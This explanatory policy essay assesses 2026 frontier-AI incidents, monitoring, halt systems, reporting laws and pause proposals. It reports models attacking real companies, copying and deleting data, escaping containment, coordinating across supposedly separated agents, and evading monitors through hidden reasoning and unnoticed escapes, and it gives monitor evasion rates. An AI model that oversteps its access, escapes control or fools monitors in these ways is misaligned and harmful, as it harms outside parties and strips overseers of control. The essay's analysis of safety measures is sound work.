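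In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after working out that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from different points.

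In July, Anthropic described three of these cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to misread or ignore evidence that they were on the real internet.

In the four cases, Anthropic found no AI system pursuing goals beyond its assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. It had run the tests without the safeguards that come with its released models, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Such cases also seem rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. These are a company's findings about its own products, but Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

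Other organisations had similar incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). During that incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for one another, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people.

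These incidents show one credible route to disaster, in which a capable model with the wrong access harms strangers before anyone stops it. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would require a system to keep control against determined opposition. No model in these cases came close to doing that.

Smaller accidents are likely to continue whether or not AI poses a risk of extinction. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, however good the safety devices. AI agents add speed and connections to systems that already fit this description. The incidents Jackson has in mind would cost millions to billions of dollars. They fall far short of a catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of AI's value.

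### How much warning would there be?

Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

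*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated test environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

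Planners may also have less time to act on a warning. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. As on the Thames, faster change calls for an earlier trigger. At that pace, models improve about as much in the year it takes to build a safeguard as they used to in two, so work on it must start when they are further from becoming dangerous.

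METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear instructions. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Still, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) similarly concludes from the summer's incidents that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Planners who rely on late warnings are taking a larger risk than they were a year ago.

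### Containment and halt systems

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company tries to contain its models. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment without internet access, and other systems monitor every use of it. OpenAI relies on isolation here because it does not think training alone can yet make a model safe. In the next stage, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a significant change in risk, and at this stage it relies more on the model's own behaviour. For public release, OpenAI adds further testing, including by outsiders for the most capable models, and looks for users who misuse its models.

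On 20 September, such a system failed after its alarm had worked. A research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers at two layers that, unlike Fukushima's defences, are independent of each other.

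OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to its paper *Control Room*. If the central halt system, also called Control Room, breaks down, the models' output stops too. This is sensible because an unnecessary halt in research wastes some computing time, while a missed one might do far more harm.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, so an hour could pass before the halt began. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the attack on Hugging Face took a matter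 of hours. OpenAI has since made the halt automatic when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

A fast halt also needs a reliable alarm. Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Half of the attacks evaded the monitoring all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. But Anthropic reports that its new monitors for blocking dangerous actions reliably catch the behaviour in all of the real incidents, though another kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

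OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, and says the wider security work has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. Suppose a company monitors $10 billion of computing a year and pays an extra $2 billion to do so. The monitoring breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500, before counting the smaller break-ins it prevents. That reduction is a plausible target for a company whose models have already broken into other firms' systems.

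If a hospital or a power company depends on an AI system, stopping it suddenly could do the kind of damage that a shutdown switch is meant to prevent. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. This power would be safer if officials could use it in steps. One commercial product already lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. These measures don't work on a model that anyone can download and run, because no central operator can switch it off.

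### Emergency plans and exercises

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that much of AI companies' disaster planning concerns the political fallout. Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are working through what the public and Congress might do after a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are mainly educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that follow. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

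Preparing for hasty legislation is reasonable. Britain imposed a lockdown in 2020 without having worked out how it would affect schools or the economy, and Congress could make a similar mistake with AI. But briefing Congress will not repair damage such as the loss of a water supply, so companies that expect a disaster within a year should at least know how they would help contain it.

Exercises can test that. In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of an attack involving a critical AI system (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Participants concluded that such an attack would need a different response plan from an ordinary hack. A useful drill establishes who may order a halt, how long the halt takes and whom the company must call. Staff should also operate the equipment during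 the drill. Setting off the automatic shutdown in a drill might have exposed the fault at OpenAI before September.

Exercises easily pass the four tests because they cost little and require no forecast except that an incident could happen. Their main danger is that they can create false confidence. Mengesha's shared registry would reduce that danger somewhat by letting companies and agencies compare their plans before relying on them.

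### Reporting and audits

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the authorities learned of the incident only in September, according to TechSpot. Other organisations could not prepare for a failure they had not heard about, and officials could not treat it as a warning.

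Several new rules deal with which AI measures to build now for the worst case. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law alongside those of California and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), covers the Illinois audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the deadline under the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies.

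| Rule | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Deadline of 31 December 2026 | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

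A report that arrives after 72 hours can make the next warning more useful, even though it comes too late to stop an attack that takes an afternoon. In the earlier warning example, with a 5 percent probability of danger, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of warnings that arrive in time saved about 24 for a government that waited, a quarter of the price of the protection. The reporting duty costs little by comparison. OpenAI (2026) already publishes a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, so similar laws elsewhere should not add much to its work.

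The penalties may be too small to change behaviour. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and its law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fine is therefore less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and a company might lose more than that by admitting to an embarrassing failure.

Audits can correct what companies say about themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic used a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue without a pause. In November, METR published a review that found the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could see this because Anthropic had given it access to internal data. An auditor who reads only what a company publishes would be much less useful.

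Even so, a group of experts was doubtful about compulsory audits. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a Delphi study at RAND, a method that collects experts' judgments over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds. They thought the desirability and feasibility of most categories were uncertain, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on.

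The experts saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what were the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that don't need it, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

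The study is a good guide to what seemed achievable in early 2025, but a weaker guide to what would work. A measure can rate badly because legislators are unlikely to pass it, and Illinois has since passed a requirement for yearly audits. The experts gave their views more than a year before the 2026 incidents. Their forecast about Washington has held up so far. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three major federal proposals on frontier AI in early December, none of which had become law.

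### Cyberattacks and pandemics

More than 100 companies signed a letter in August 2026 warning that AI could help attackers strike hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services within months, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. OpenAI, which released the letter, sells AI to defenders and so has a commercial interest in the warning. But some of the danger already exists. Curi reports that a single attacker, allegedly using AI tools, stole data on tens of thousands of customers in a campaign against South Korean financial firms.

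OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage while access to the best models is limited, because they can use the models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. If so, waiting for a major attack before building defenses would waste the period when they are easiest to build.

Most damage from a cyberattack is reversible. Banks can restore accounts and engineers can restart a power station, but patients may die while a hospital's systems are down. Cyber defence therefore only partly passes the test of irreversibility, but ordinary expected value is enough to justify the basic measures. Suppose a hospital can pay $1 million a year to be able to work for a week without its network, and a week's outage would otherwise cost it $50 million. The spending breaks even if the chance of such an outage is 2 percent a year, whatever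 the cause.

The expensive measures are harder to judge. Security chiefs at large companies have bigger budgets but are struggling to decide how to spend them, according to Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026). They could reasonably start with backups and manual controls, which limit the damage from unforeseen attacks, and then fix the flaws that would expose the most people.

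The tests agree more closely for an engineered pandemic. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and a factory that takes years to build won't help in time if construction starts once the disease is spreading. The 2026 incidents involved computers, so they are not evidence that AI can help someone make a pathogen. But Shulman and Thornley's case for pandemic spending is based on the record of past pandemics, so it holds even if AI adds nothing to the danger.

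AI companies can also add cheap barriers. OpenAI uses programs that block help with biological weapons and limits its specialist life sciences model to vetted users. It also supports building defences against AI-enabled biological threats. However, the fourth test excludes some biodefence, such as research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

### Should governments pause AI development now?

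Two proposals in Congress would go much further than reporting and audits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to.

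Supporters of a pause can now quote the companies. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on training to make its models safe. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, and it wants a coordinated and verifiable way to pace development. If developers cannot tell how a model will behave, and outsiders are losing the ability to monitor it, waiting for a clear warning risks harm that nobody could reverse, whereas a pause can be lifted. AISI, for example, stopped its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident, said what it would change before restarting them, and resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

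AI companies can't be expected to slow down for long by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and each falls behind if it stops while the other continues. If they agree to slow down together, they may face antitrust claims, and TechSpot reports that their calls for a slowdown have already helped trigger a lawsuit. A law that bound all AI companies would solve both problems.

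A short pause would need to lower extinction risk only slightly to justify its cost. At $34 trillion for each percentage point of risk, a pause costing the United States $100 billion would break even by lowering the risk by 0.003 points, or about one chance in 34,000. A stronger objection to such a pause is that it could raise the risk. A rival country might continue development, and attackers would still have the models that anyone can download, while defenders would have to wait for better ones.

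A pause would also delay safer models. In a simulation based on the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer Claude models. Stopping at Mythos 5 would have delayed those newer models. Supporters of a pause can answer that 30 percent is still alarming, that the result may not carry over to real situations, and that a well-designed pause would let safety training continue.

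Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules written in advance cannot prevent harm that nobody could have foreseen. Regulators usually manage risk by listing what could go wrong and judging how likely it is. Howell argues that this suits older software but not generative AI, which keeps changing and which people use within social systems that nobody fully understands. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and so recommends that governments write rules for particular uses and arrange compensation, for example through insurance.

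This is a serious problem for a ban based on a list of traits, because legislators could easily list traits that turn out to be harmless and miss the dangerous one. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the Sanders bill would cover existing systems. The liability in the SAFE AI Act draft is closer to what Howell recommends, because it applies whether or not anyone predicted the harm.

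Howell's argument is weaker against a general pause or a halt system, because neither requires knowing what will go wrong. Compensation also works only for losses that people survive and insurers can pay for. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so unforeseeable harm is as good a reason for taking precautions as for relying on remedies afterwards.

The four tests therefore give conflicting results for a long pause. Extinction would be irreversible, and the evidence on monitoring suggests that a warning might come too late. But the 2026 incidents don't establish a route to extinction, and nobody has shown that a pause wouldn't create grave dangers of its own. People can reasonably support or oppose a pause depending on whether they expect other countries to join it or race ahead. More evidence about AI models wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is mostly about what governments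 would do.

Giving the government the power to order a pause is easier to defend than ordering one. Congress could pass the law, train inspectors and test ways of checking compliance without stopping anyone yet, just as the US government could have made the flu vaccine in 1976 and waited to inject it. This preparation can't wait for an emergency, because most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as the whole dangerous period in Gan's full-speed scenario. A government could abuse the power, for instance to punish a company it disliked, so the law would need stated triggers, a time limit and court review.

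Those who want a pause now will object that the trigger may never go off because monitoring is weakening. One answer is to require evidence for continuing rather than for stopping. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios that pacing AI should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went some way towards this by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

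Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous. Requiring that rigour today might stop frontier training indefinitely, while a much weaker standard might not prevent any training at all.
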